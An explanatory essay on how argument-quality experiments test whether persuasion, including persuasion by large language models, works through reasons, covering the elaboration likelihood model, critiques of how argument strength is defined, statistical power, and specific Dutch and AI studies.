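# What Small or Null Argument-Quality Effects Show in AI Persuasion Experiments

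## How strong and weak arguments are used to test whether persuasion works through reasons

Persuasion experiments measure whether a message changes what people believe or want. Psychologists have run them for decades with speeches, editorials and advertisements, and researchers now run many with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants read a short text that a model wrote, or chat with the model for a few minutes, and the researchers check whether their opinions have changed. They often have, but this result alone doesn't show why. People may have changed their minds because the model gave them good reasons, or because its writing was fluent and sounded confident.

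One way to test whether persuasion works through reasons is to write strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, give each version to a different group, and compare how much each group's attitudes or beliefs change. Argument quality means how good the reasons in a message are, by the study's stated standard. The argument-quality effect is the change after strong arguments minus the change after weak ones. When researchers cannot distinguish this difference from zero, they call the result a null. A null result does not by itself show that reasons played no part in the persuasion.

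### The basic experiment

*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) is a clear example of the design. The researchers gave 160 undergraduates a booklet of twelve advertisements, the sixth of which was for "Edge", a fictional disposable razor. Each student saw either a strong or a weak version of the Edge advertisement, chosen at random. In the strong version, the handle was "tapered and ribbed to prevent slipping" and the blade had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor in direct tests. In the weak version, the razor came in various sizes, shapes and colors, and was "designed with the bathroom in mind". The researchers also varied who endorsed the razor (sports stars or ordinary citizens) and how much the product mattered to the student, which made eight conditions of 20 students each.

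Afterwards the students rated the razor on three scales from −4 to +4, and the researchers averaged the three. The mean rating was 1.65 among students who had read the strong arguments and −0.35 among those who had read the weak ones. The argument-quality effect is the difference, 2.00 points. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should have differed only by chance beforehand, so the researchers could attribute a gap this large to the arguments. But no group rated the razor without seeing an advertisement for it, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from strong arguments raising ratings and how much from weak ones lowering them.

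People often have opinions about taxes or vaccines before a study begins, unlike opinions about an imaginary razor, so many studies with LLMs ask for an opinion both before and after the message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes that design and a simpler one in which a control group gets no message. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Participants rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or flipped through static information cards, and then rated the belief again.

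Whether a model persuades is separate from the argument-quality effect, which is the difference in persuasion between its strong and weak arguments. Suppose support for a policy rises by 12 points after a model's strong arguments and by 11 after its weak ones. The model is clearly persuasive, but the argument-quality effect is only one point. This pattern makes people suspect that something other than reasons caused the change. If neither version had changed support, there would be no persuasion to explain.

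### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) around such experiments. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the content of a message. When people are motivated and able to elaborate, they take the "central route", which means they weigh the arguments and are persuaded more by strong ones than weak ones. When they lack motivation or ability, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as an endorser's fame or a source's expertise. Argument quality should then matter less and the cues more.

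The theory does not equate the central route with rationality or the peripheral route with irrationality. Petty and colleagues describe the central route as "thoughtful (though not necessarily rational)". A person can think hard and still reason badly. Relying on cues can also be sensible, and Petty and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Miller and colleagues that it may be "irrational to scrutinize the plethora of counterattitudinal messages received daily". A feature expected to work as a cue can also serve as evidence. In an earlier study with a shampoo advertisement, Petty and Cacioppo had expected the endorsers' attractiveness to matter mainly to students with no stake in the product, but it mattered equally to all the students. The researchers later suspected that this was because the endorsers' hair served as evidence of the shampoo's quality.

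### The worry about bypassing reason

Null results are of interest because of philosophy as much as psychology. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, and often say that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to deliberate. Akbulut and colleagues apply this contrast to AI, defining rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and manipulation as working by "circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". An argument-quality experiment seems to test this difference directly, because if people are persuaded only by evidence that survives their scrutiny, weak evidence should fail more often than strong evidence.

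Bypassing reason is hard to define, however. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers several definitions. A literal definition fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulative. A looser definition that covers any non-rational influence would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Some philosophers have therefore kept only the claim that manipulation is in some way opposed to reason. Moti Gorin, for example, describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" and adds that it need not bypass the target's rationality at all.

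Gorin's version is closer to what the experiment can measure. If argument quality truly had no effect, then people's attitudes did not track the quality of the reasons they were given. They may have ignored the reasons, or they may have read every word and been fooled by the weak ones, in which case they did reason, but badly.

### The inference, and what it takes for granted

The non-rational reading is the inference from a null argument-quality effect to influence that did not run through people's assessment of reasons. Written out, it is short:

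1. If people were responding to reasons, better reasons would move them more.
2. Better reasons did not move them more.
3. So they were not responding to reasons.

The logic is valid, but the first premise holds only if the experiment meets several other conditions, which reports of null results often omit.

- The arguments really differ in quality. If the "weak" set is nearly as good as the "strong" one, a perfectly rational reader will treat them alike. Researchers often sort arguments by how test readers react to them, and a later section takes up the circularity in that.
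- Readers can see the difference. When Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, asked participants to judge a standard set of strong and weak arguments, the participants noticed that the weak ones promised less desirable results but not that they were less likely to be true. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) put the same set through a formal checklist and found flaws of both kinds. The participants had missed half of what was wrong.
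- Readers are motivated to look. In the razor study the argument-quality effect was much smaller among students who expected to take home toothpaste than among those about to choose a razor.
- The outcome measure can register the difference. If both groups end near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect hides whatever gap there was.
- The sample is large enough for a real difference to stand out from chance.
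- The topic is typical. A null on one policy may reflect something odd about that policy, and Akbulut and colleagues found that a single model's influence differed between public policy, finance and health.

The razor study also shows that finding an effect of argument quality can depend on the measure. Besides rating the razor, the students wrote down the thoughts they had while looking at the advertisement. They listed barely more than one thought each about the product, and argument quality made no difference to this measure. Petty and colleagues think they asked too late, after all twelve advertisements. Argument quality also did not affect how many of the razor's selling points students could recall. If the study had measured only thoughts and recall, it would have found a null result among the same students whose attitudes differed by two points.

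Better arguments should persuade people more if people respond to reasons, the arguments differ in quality, readers can see the difference, and the test's other assumptions hold. A null result shows that at least one of these conditions is false. To conclude that people weren't responding to reasons, a study must give independent grounds for believing that the other conditions held.

### Reading the numbers

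The other premise, that better reasons did not move people more, also needs care, because researchers usually report that the difference was "not statistically significant". In an invented example, fifty people read strong arguments for a policy, and their support afterwards averages 62 out of 100. Fifty others read weak arguments, and their support averages 58. Within each group the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around their average, is 20 points.

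Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 4 / 20 = 0.2. It lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) and warns that they are arbitrary. A *d* of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen reader of the strong arguments has about a 56 percent chance of being more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the weak ones.

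Partial eta squared is the variation an effect accounts for, divided by that variation plus the unexplained variation. In the example it is 0.01, or one percent.

The *p*-value, about 0.32 here, is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect and the test's other assumptions held. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is 0.05 or less, so this one is null.

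A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the same kind of test would not reject at the 0.05 threshold. Here it runs from about −4 to 12 points. It is the most useful number in the example because it shows that the null result is compatible with strong arguments doing slightly worse than weak ones, or as much as 12 points better. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a *p*-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent, or even that it is small. In the example, the data fit a true effect of 8 points as well as they fit zero, since both are 4 points from the observed effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these statistics are widespread even among people with advanced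 training.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With fifty people per group, the power to detect a true difference of 4 points is about 17 percent. Such a study would find no significant difference about 83 times in 100 if strong arguments had that advantage, and 95 times in 100 if they had none, so a null result provides almost no evidence about whether the advantage exists. Reaching 80 percent power would require nearly 400 people in each group.

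The usual minimum for statistical power is 80 percent, which Lakens explains comes from treating a false positive as four times as serious as a missed effect. That weighting makes sense for researchers claiming to have found an effect, but not for those who take a null result as evidence that persuasion doesn't work through reasons, because their main risk is missing a real effect. They should aim for higher power and decide before seeing the data what the smallest difference is that would matter for their question. If a difference of 5 points would matter, an interval that extends to 12 does not rule it out.

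### When a null is about AI

A study might meet all these conditions and still find that a model's weak arguments work as well as its strong ones. This could be because people respond to that subject in the same way whoever is arguing. The null result is evidence of something specific to AI only if human persuaders with comparable arguments do show an argument-quality effect. Some experiments already include human persuaders. For example, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI advisers with human ones. But the comparison needs strong and weak arguments from both the AI and the humans.

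Strong and weak arguments from people and models are hard to make comparable, because the two argue differently when left to themselves. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the models' messages were longer and more complex than the humans', with more conviction and less hedging. If each side writes its own strong and weak versions, the experiment compares styles as well as persuaders. How readers process the messages also matters. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls for experiments that compare models with humans while varying whether the target takes the central or the peripheral route. That is the right experiment for studying argument quality, since a difference between persuaders might appear only among people who are paying attention.

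To compare how much argument quality matters for human and AI persuaders, researchers have to estimate the difference between the two argument-quality effects, with its own confidence interval. Finding a significant effect for humans and a nonsignificant one for AI does not establish that the effects differ. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two trials that both observe a difference of exactly 3, but one has a *p*-value of 0.003 and the other, which is less precise, has a *p*-value of 0.13. If the more precise trial had used human persuaders and the less precise one an AI, comparing the *p*-values could lead a reader to conclude that argument quality matters only when humans argue, even though the estimated effects are identical.

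## The comprehensive-exam arguments and the circular check of their strength

An argument-quality experiment needs weak arguments that really are weaker than the strong ones. Many of the classic studies took theirs from a single set of eighteen short arguments, nine strong and nine weak, that Petty and Cacioppo used for a proposed "senior comprehensive exam" at American universities. Students would have to pass this exam in their major before they could graduate.

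The first strong argument is that, in a five-year study at Duke University, "the grade point average of undergraduates has increased by 31%" since Duke introduced the exam, while grades at comparable schools without one rose by only 8 percent. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* summarizes the weak arguments. One is that the exam leads to "an increase of students' anxiety", and another is that it leads to more parental support. The dispute is about how Petty and Cacioppo decided which arguments were strong, although most people could say which of these makes the best case for an exam.

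### Strength as readers' approval

*Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) describes how researchers use readers' reactions to classify messages as strong or weak. One group rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. The researchers build one message from the top-rated arguments and another from the bottom-rated ones, then ask a second group to report their thoughts while reading. Messages count as strong if "the thoughts that they generate are predominantly favorable" and weak if the thoughts are mostly unfavorable.

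This procedure doesn't require anyone to say what is wrong with the weak arguments. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995), O'Keefe quotes Petty and Cacioppo acknowledging that they "have ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent".

This makes the elaboration likelihood model hard to test. It predicts that strong arguments will persuade careful readers more than weak ones will, but strong arguments are, by definition, the ones people react well to when they think carefully. In a 1990 textbook, which the 2002 paper quotes, O'Keefe compared the finding to the announcement that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". If an experiment fails to find the predicted difference, researchers can only conclude that their arguments weren't properly strong and weak or that their readers weren't really thinking, not that the model is wrong.

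The objection goes slightly too far. The definition concerns thoughts and the experiments measure attitudes, so people could in principle think well of a message and keep their old opinion. Other students might also react differently from the test group. And the definition doesn't determine how much the argument-quality effect shrinks when readers have no stake in the issue, which many of the experiments were designed to measure. For attentive readers, though, the prediction amounts to saying, as O'Keefe later put it, that messages with one good effect on people tend to have another.

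*The paradox of argument strength* (2024) shows how easily researchers end up blaming their materials. It tested what happens when a persuader adds weak arguments to a strong one. In the first study the weak arguments added to the persuasive effect, and in the second they diluted it. The researchers suspected that participants in the first study had seen the weak arguments as too similar to the strong one. Participants had rated the strong argument 0.78 points above the weak ones in the first study and 1.31 points above them in the second. The researchers may well be right, but the ratings alone can't show that 0.78 is too small a gap, and probably nobody would have questioned the gap if the first study had come out like the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding how large a gap they need before they see how persuasive the messages were.

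### The defense that it only measures thinking

Defenders of the model reasonably reply that they never meant to offer a theory of good argument, and that they use strong and weak messages "to gauge the extent of message processing" (Petty and Wegener, 1999). For example, researchers might take two messages that reliably get opposite reactions from people who think about them, and give both to people in a quiet room and to people in a noisy one. If the gap in attitudes is 2 points in the quiet room and 0.2 in the noisy one, the noise probably kept people from thinking. The researchers can infer this without knowing why the arguments get those reactions.

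The empirical definition is fine for that purpose. O'Keefe objects that we learn nothing from it about which features of a message persuade people, but someone studying distraction may not need to know that.

The defense fails once researchers use the same test to judge whether an influence was rational. The non-rational reading depends on a comparison with better reasons, but the test identifies reasons that people like better, and people can like bad reasons even after careful thought. O'Keefe cites evidence that attentive readers overweight a single vivid example relative to statistics that summarize many cases. A test group with this bias might classify a story about one successful graduate as a strong argument for the exam and a dull but sound table of results as a weak one. Readers who share the bias would then show a large argument-quality effect, and their mistake would make them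 look rational. Readers who saw through the story and gave the table proper weight might show no effect or a reversed one, and on the non-rational reading they would be classed as having ignored reasons.

Even when the test works as intended, a small effect means that people thought little, which can be sensible (O'Keefe gives the example of choosing a candy bar). Concluding that the influence was non-rational requires a separate argument that they should have thought more.

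### Scoring the arguments without asking readers

In 1995 O'Keefe called for a standard of argument quality that does not depend on how people react. He expected the exam arguments to do well by such a standard, since the strong ones seemed to have more relevant evidence, less self-interested sources and more attractive benefits. The 2002 Dutch paper tested this.

Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, analyzed each of the eighteen arguments using Schellens and Verhoeven's catalog of argument types, which gives questions for finding the weak points of each type. All eighteen arguments have the same overall form: the exam leads to some result, the result is desirable, so the exam is desirable. Each also has its own supporting steps. The Duke argument, for example, includes the explanation that grades rose because students worked harder and faculty taught better. The judges saw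 no reason to doubt that grades had risen, but they found a weakness even in this strong argument, since grades might plausibly have risen because students stopped wasting time on irrelevant subjects.

The judges then counted the positive and negative answers about each argument and set neutral ones aside. For the strong arguments, 89.66 percent of the answers were positive and 3.10 percent were negative. For the weak arguments, 71.41 percent were positive and 25.30 percent were negative. Both differences were statistically significant, although the comparison included only nine strong and nine weak arguments.

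This answers part of O'Keefe's objection. The strong exam arguments are better by a standard that doesn't depend on how students react to them. When attentive students prefer them, that is a real finding, because the students could have preferred the arguments that did worse on the checklist.

It does not resolve the problem with the empirical definition, however. The scores apply only to these eighteen arguments, and a new set chosen by the same procedure would need its own analysis. The paper also does not report whether the judges knew which arguments Petty and Cacioppo had called strong, or how often the two judges agreed. The "weak" arguments got favorable answers to about seven in ten questions, so a reader who found them acceptable would not have been badly wrong.

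The analysis also doesn't show what students were responding to. The strong arguments promise consequences that are both more desirable and more likely, and either difference could have moved the students. Some of the weak arguments may hardly count as arguments for the exam. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, examined weak arguments from published studies and found that some promised consequences that didn't matter to the participants, while others promised plainly undesirable ones and so were in effect counterarguments. The argument that the exam will make students anxious looks like a counterargument of this kind. A student who likes the exam less after hearing it has responded to a good reason against the exam. Comparing that student with one who heard about higher grades is a poor test of whether either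 can tell a good argument from a bad one for the same conclusion.

### Asking participants how strong the arguments were

Many researchers skip the thought-listing and ask participants to judge the arguments. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), participants rated how persuasive the arguments were from 1 to 9 as the manipulation check. In the first experiment, the average rating was about 5.05 in the strong-argument conditions and about 4.45 in the weak-argument conditions.

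O'Keefe thinks that checks of this kind confuse a property of a message with readers' perception of it, and illustrates this with an experiment on message length. A researcher writes a long message and a short one, then asks readers how long they were. If the readers notice no difference, the messages still differ in length, and the answers only show how readers perceived them. The same is true of argument strength, where this confusion can mislead researchers in two ways.

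The check can pass even when the arguments don't differ in quality. For example, two groups might read the same reasons for a new railway line, with a famous engineer's name on only one version. If the name won people over, that group would rate the arguments as stronger and the check would pass, because people who have been persuaded of an idea tend to think the case for it was good.

The check can also fail when it should pass. In another invented experiment, both groups read that employment in a city rose after a tax cut. The weak version adds that employment rose just as much in neighboring cities with no tax cut, which ruins the argument. If readers overlook the implication, both versions persuade them equally and get the same ratings. The researcher concludes from the failed check that the materials were no good and abandons the study. But the materials were fine, and the study had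 found what it was designed to look for, a flaw that readers didn't respond to.

Experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024 show how closely ratings follow people's opinions. Participants described a political position they held, and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, wrote four arguments for it and four against. In one experiment, participants rated all eight on a seven-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". When they cared deeply about the issue, they rated the arguments for their own side 2.69 points higher on average than those against it, compared with only about half a point when they cared less. Some of the larger gap may be justified, if people tend to care most about positions with good arguments behind them. But the same model wrote both sides, and 2.69 points is a lot on a scale that spans only six.

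Random assignment does not remove this problem, because people rate the arguments after reading them, when opinions may have changed more in one group than in the other. If people's ratings depend on their opinions, that difference will affect the ratings, whatever caused it.

### Do ratings predict persuasion?

Zhao and colleagues (2011) developed the best-known questionnaire for this purpose, the nine-question perceived argument strength scale. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019) list some of its questions, which ask whether a statement is believable, convincing and important to the reader. Others ask about the positive and negative thoughts it prompted, or whether it would help the reader's friends, for instance to quit smoking. Zhao and colleagues tested the scale on public service announcements against smoking and drugs, and found that the scores agreed closely with thought-listing. This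 agreement is useful to a health agency that wants to know how an audience will take an announcement, but it gives less support for using the scale to check argument quality, because O'Keefe called thought-listing circular.

Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022), in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, used eight of the nine questions in an experiment with 121 people in the Netherlands. They wrote arguments for 24 policy proposals and made each one better or worse by rules fixed in advance. To argue for subsidizing eco-friendly washing machines, for instance, they predicted either a significant or a slight fall in water bills, and cited either a committee of the European Parliament or a washing machine manufacturer. The check succeeded, because arguments that were good in both respects averaged 4.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, and arguments that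 were poor in both averaged 3.93. But people accepted the proposals almost equally, at 4.89 and 4.80, which was a null result for persuasion.

Each participant rated the strength of one group of proposals and said how far they accepted a different group. The ratings show what people notice when a questionnaire makes them examine an argument, but not what they notice unprompted. They therefore don't establish that people saw the difference in quality and ignored it, as someone inclined to the non-rational reading might say.

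The overall correlation between ratings and acceptance in this study was 0.77, which Hornikx and colleagues take as support for the scale. It could equally mean that people rated arguments highly when they would have liked the proposals anyway. That would explain why the deliberate changes in quality shifted the ratings but did not change acceptance.

In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with data on both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message rated more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58 percent of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 66 percent, so the ratings may be of some use. But even at the top of that range, the higher-rated message would be the less persuasive one about a third of the time.

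This seems to clash with a well-known result. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. It concluded that ratings are useful for choosing between messages. O'Keefe replies that the correlation compares people, while the choice is between messages. Smokers who already plan to quit may find every antismoking advertisement persuasive, and they are also more likely to quit. Ratings and quitting would then be correlated even if the advertisements had no effect. O'Keefe made up scores for three messages in which the correlation across people is 0.96, but the message with the highest average rating is the least persuasive. (O'Keefe had earlier treated the two comparisons as equivalent,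 and quotes the passage as a clear example of the error.) When he compared messages with messages across 35 studies, the average correlation was close to zero, at −0.05.

Some evidence points the other way. The GPT-3 researchers cite a validation experiment in which arguments that people rated as more persuasive often moved opinions further. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) found, in two sets of survey data with about 200 people each, that a statistical model in which perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion fits better than one in which persuasion comes first. If that holds generally, cases like the railway example, where people are persuaded first and admire the arguments afterwards, may be less common than O'Keefe's critique suggests. The ratings would still not measure argument quality, because a bad argument can impress people and persuade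 them for that reason.

### Weak arguments from a language model

Researchers who study AI persuasion can quickly get a strong and a weak version of any argument by asking a model for both, but the model may not write what they asked for. A model asked for a weak argument for charging drivers to enter a city might write that the charge "could perhaps reduce traffic a little", which is the usual good reason with hedging added. Readers who judge messages by their content would respond to this version much like the strong one, and researchers could mistakenly conclude from the null result that readers had ignored the reasons.

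The model might also make the weak version shorter, vaguer or clumsier. If the strong version then persuades more people, the researchers can't tell whether better reasons or better writing caused the difference.

The GPT-3 experiments show that a model can greatly change the tone of a reply while keeping its main argument. One participant wanted the government to move money from war to fighting pollution. GPT-3 wrote a civil reply and an abusive one, and both relied mainly on the danger to national security. The researchers intended this difference in tone, but a request for "strong" and "weak" arguments could accidentally produce arguments that also differ mainly in tone.

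A model can make the strong version of an argument look stronger by inventing a statistic. The argument would then score high on a checklist that rewards specific evidence, but a fact-checker would reject it. So researchers have to say beforehand whether an argument counts as strong if it would be good were its claims true, or only if its claims are also true. These two standards can rank the same pair of messages in opposite orders.

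Having a model rate the texts doesn't settle the matter, because its rating of persuasiveness is still only a reaction to the text. If the same model wrote the arguments, it may give higher ratings for the features it added to make them look strong. If its developers trained it to match human ratings of persuasiveness, it will tend to reproduce the flaws in those ratings. A model is more useful for a narrower job, such as answering a fixed list of questions about each argument without being told which condition the argument belongs to. Researchers can then compare a sample of its answers with those of human experts.

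Human ratings of AI arguments need the same care. The GPT-3 researchers considered whether the model's arguments might be too weak to change anyone's mind. They had 200 people compare its arguments with human ones from Kialo, a website where volunteers write and refine arguments on public questions. The raters preferred GPT-3's arguments 45 percent of the time. Each comparison was between arguments for the same side, which makes the raters' own politics less of a problem. The result is decent evidence that people found the two sources about equally convincing, but it doesn't show that the arguments were equally sound.

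### Checks that don't depend on persuasion

The simplest alternative is to write down what makes an argument bad before writing any. In 2023 Hoffmann and Catrambone published eight criteria for recognizing objectively bad arguments, with instructions for applying them. They started from the older idea that reasons should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Philosophers disagree about the full theory of good argument, but O'Keefe thinks people can often agree that one particular argument is better than another, which is all an experiment needs. The researcher then takes a sound argument and introduces one specific flaw, as Hornikx and colleagues did when they replaced a parliamentary committee with a manufacturer. Because everything else stays the same, the researcher can say exactly what readers would have to notice.

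Preset criteria let a researcher be sure that an argument has a flaw, but not that the flaw matters much. For example, a manufacturer with an interest in selling washing machines may still be right about how much water they use. If the flaw weakens the argument only slightly, a sensible reader will be only slightly less convinced, and a small argument-quality effect then reflects a correct response.

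Expert coding can help show how serious the problem is. People trained in argumentation, or in the subject of the message, score all the texts in random order without knowing which ones the researchers meant to be weak. They should work separately, and the researchers should report how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Two coders who each call half of the arguments strong will agree on about half of them by chance. The same coders can score length, clarity and confidence of tone, which should be equal in both versions. Experts have political opinions too, so it helps to include arguments for both sides of the issue and check whether coders give higher scores to the side they favor.

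Neither method shows that ordinary readers can see what the experts see. To test this, researchers need a separate group from the same population as the main experiment to say what, if anything, is wrong with each argument. Some of them should get the strong version, because people who look for faults usually find some. If 70 percent name the planted flaw in the weak version and 10 percent claim to find it in the strong one, readers can see the flaw, and a null result in the main experiment needs another explanation. Participants may not have been paying attention, or they may have noticed the flaw and not cared. If the figures are 12 and 10 percent, few readers notice the planted flaw, so the null result doesn't show how they would respond to a difference they could see.

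Keeping the groups separate matters because looking for flaws changes how people read. Hornikx and colleagues expected a long session of evaluating arguments to make participants unusually critical, so they first asked participants how far they accepted some proposals, then had them evaluate the arguments for others.

We have some reason to expect that readers can pass such a test. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) asked people in interviews why they found one argument stronger than another, the explanations included general criteria from informal logic. In *Arguing about desirable consequences* (Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens, 2012), 235 people with no training in argumentation theory rated 30 claims backed by different kinds of argument. Hornikx and colleagues cite it among several studies in which people accepted claims more readily when the supporting arguments were stronger.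 But it depends on the flaw, and readers may miss even one that a researcher planted by explicit criteria and expected to be obvious. This happened in the experiment that accompanied the 2002 analysis, where hardly anyone mentioned the flaws when listing their thoughts.

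## Two null results of different precision: a Dutch exam study and a GPT-4 study

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* reports the experiment that accompanied the 2002 analysis. The researchers weakened arguments by explicit rules and found no argument-quality effect among 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. That sample is too small to establish that the flaws made no difference to the students' attitudes. The experiment otherwise suits the non-rational reading, since the weak arguments had real flaws and half of the students had a stake in the issue. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear differences between the messages they compared, with about sixty times as many people. Their null result is much more precise, although it concerns a different question.

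### Weakening the case for an oral exam

The Nijmegen students read a text in favor of an oral exam that students would have to take before graduating, similar to Petty and Cacioppo's comprehensive exam. Half read that the exam would be introduced at their own university the following year, and the rest read that it would be introduced at the University of Leiden in about ten years. Half of each group read strong arguments and half read weak ones, so each of the four versions had 15 readers.

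Both versions promised the same three benefits, which kept the desirability of the outcomes constant. They differed in the evidence that the exam would produce those benefits:

- Grades had risen by 34 percent at a university with the exam. The weak version added that this university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, so the tutorials might explain the rise.
- The exam had made teachers better. The strong version cited the Ministry of Education, and the weak version cited a teacher at Ghent University, who was hardly a neutral judge of whether teachers there had improved.
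- Graduates earned higher starting salaries. The strong version gave examples from the universities of Brussels and Leuven. The weak version gave one example, from a hotel and catering school.

The researchers ran several pilots to test whether readers noticed the weaknesses, and revised the texts where necessary. The three flaws are not equally serious. The sentence about tutorials leaves little reason to credit the exam with the better grades, while the teacher at Ghent is a less serious problem because a teacher there might be biased and still be right.

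After reading, the students spent about three minutes listing their thoughts on the subject and marked each thought as positive, negative or neutral. They then rated the exam on four five-point scales (wanted or unwanted, good or bad, nice or unpleasant, sensible or not), and the researchers combined the ratings into one attitude score.

Every *F* value for attitude was below 1, so the groups differed no more than expected by chance. An *F* value is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation that chance alone would produce, and it averages about 1 when there is no effect. The Nijmegen paper concludes that the result contradicts Petty and Cacioppo's claim about highly involved readers.

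### How little sixty students can rule out

The standard error of a difference is how far the estimate typically falls from the true difference by chance. For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of Cohen's *d* is roughly the square root of 2/*n*. With 30 readers of strong arguments and 30 of weak ones, it is about 0.26.

The smallest true difference that a study has 80 percent power to detect is about 2.8 times its standard error. A result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80 percent of results to pass that threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, uses the same multiplier. For the Nijmegen study, the smallest detectable difference is 0.72, or 0.74 by an exact calculation for small samples. Both are close to what researchers conventionally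 call a large effect. If the true difference had been 0.5, a medium effect, the study would have failed to find a significant difference about half the time.

The Dutch study is even less able to detect the effect the theory predicts, which should appear mainly among readers with a stake in the issue. Only 30 of the 60 students were highly involved, and 15 of them read strong arguments while 15 read weak ones. With groups that small, the study has 80 percent power only if *d* is at least about 1.06. An effect that large means that a random reader of the strong arguments would like the exam more than a random reader of the weak ones about 77 percent of the time. Pooling all 60 students doesn't help much if the theory is right. If strong arguments had an advantage of *d* = 0.8 among the involved students and none among the others, the average advantage would be 0.4, and the study would fail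 to detect it about two times in three.

Testing whether involvement changes the argument-quality effect is even harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own chance error. If argument quality had no effect on the less involved students, its effect on the highly involved ones would have to be nearly 1.5 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

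These figures describe what the study could be expected to find before anyone collected the data, while the confidence interval gives the effect sizes that are compatible with the results. In a comparison of two conditions, an *F* below 1 means that the observed difference is smaller than one standard error, so *d* was between −0.26 and 0.26. The 95 percent interval extends about 0.52 to either side of the observed *d*, so its upper end could be as high as 0.77.

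For the involved students alone, the reported *F* values are compatible with an observed advantage for strong arguments of up to about 0.5, and with an interval that reaches above 1.2. Nobody would describe an experiment that allows for an effect this large as evidence that readers ignored argument quality. (Many Labs 3, a much larger replication project, is a better guide to how big the effect is likely to be.)

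The evidence that the involvement manipulation worked was also weak. Students who read about their own university reported more involvement than the others, *t*(58) = 1.82. The paper gives this as *p* < .05, which holds only for a one-sided test; the usual two-sided *p*-value is about 0.07. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, is defensible here because the researchers had good reason for their prediction. But the estimated difference was about 0.47 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.99. The "highly involved" students may have been only slightly more involved than the rest, and the ELM makes no strong prediction about such students.

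Another problem is that the attitude score probably mixed students' judgments of the exam's merits with their dread of taking it. Students who expected to take the exam listed fewer positive thoughts than the others, and some rated it sensible and good but also unwanted and unpleasant. The researchers plausibly suggest that these students disliked the prospect of a heavy exam. Better evidence about starting salaries might persuade a student that the exam is sensible without making it more pleasant, and averaging the scales would then hide part of the effect.

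Finally, all four groups read a text in favor of the exam and reported their attitudes only afterwards, so the study can't rule out that the texts had no effect on attitudes.

### Two thoughts out of 302

The students' lists of thoughts are more informative than their attitudes. Only two of the 302 thoughts they wrote across the whole experiment mentioned a weakness in the arguments. The Nijmegen researchers consider it more likely that readers didn't see the flaws than that they saw them but weren't influenced by them.

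Only half of the students read the weakened version, so mentions of its flaws should be compared with the roughly 150 thoughts from those 30 people. At most two of the 30 wrote down a flaw. If exactly two did, the 95 percent interval for the share of such readers who would write one down runs from about 1 to 22 percent. The sample is much too small to show that attitudes were equal, but it is large enough to show that most readers did not mention the flaws, because estimating a proportion close to zero takes far fewer people than measuring a small difference between two averages.

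Still, people can notice a flaw without writing it down. The researchers asked for thoughts on the subject of the message, and a student with three minutes might use them to complain about exam stress. I expect some readers noticed the tutorials and didn't mention them. But I would be surprised if most readers had spotted the problem and almost none had mentioned it.

If the students missed the flaws, the non-rational reading is much less convincing. A student who reads that grades rose by 34 percent, overlooks the tutorials and concludes that the exam works has reasoned badly, but has still responded to a reason. The students' attitudes correlated at 0.59 with the balance of their positive and negative thoughts. This is consistent with persuasion that worked through thinking, but students who disliked the exam from the start would also have listed more negative thoughts.

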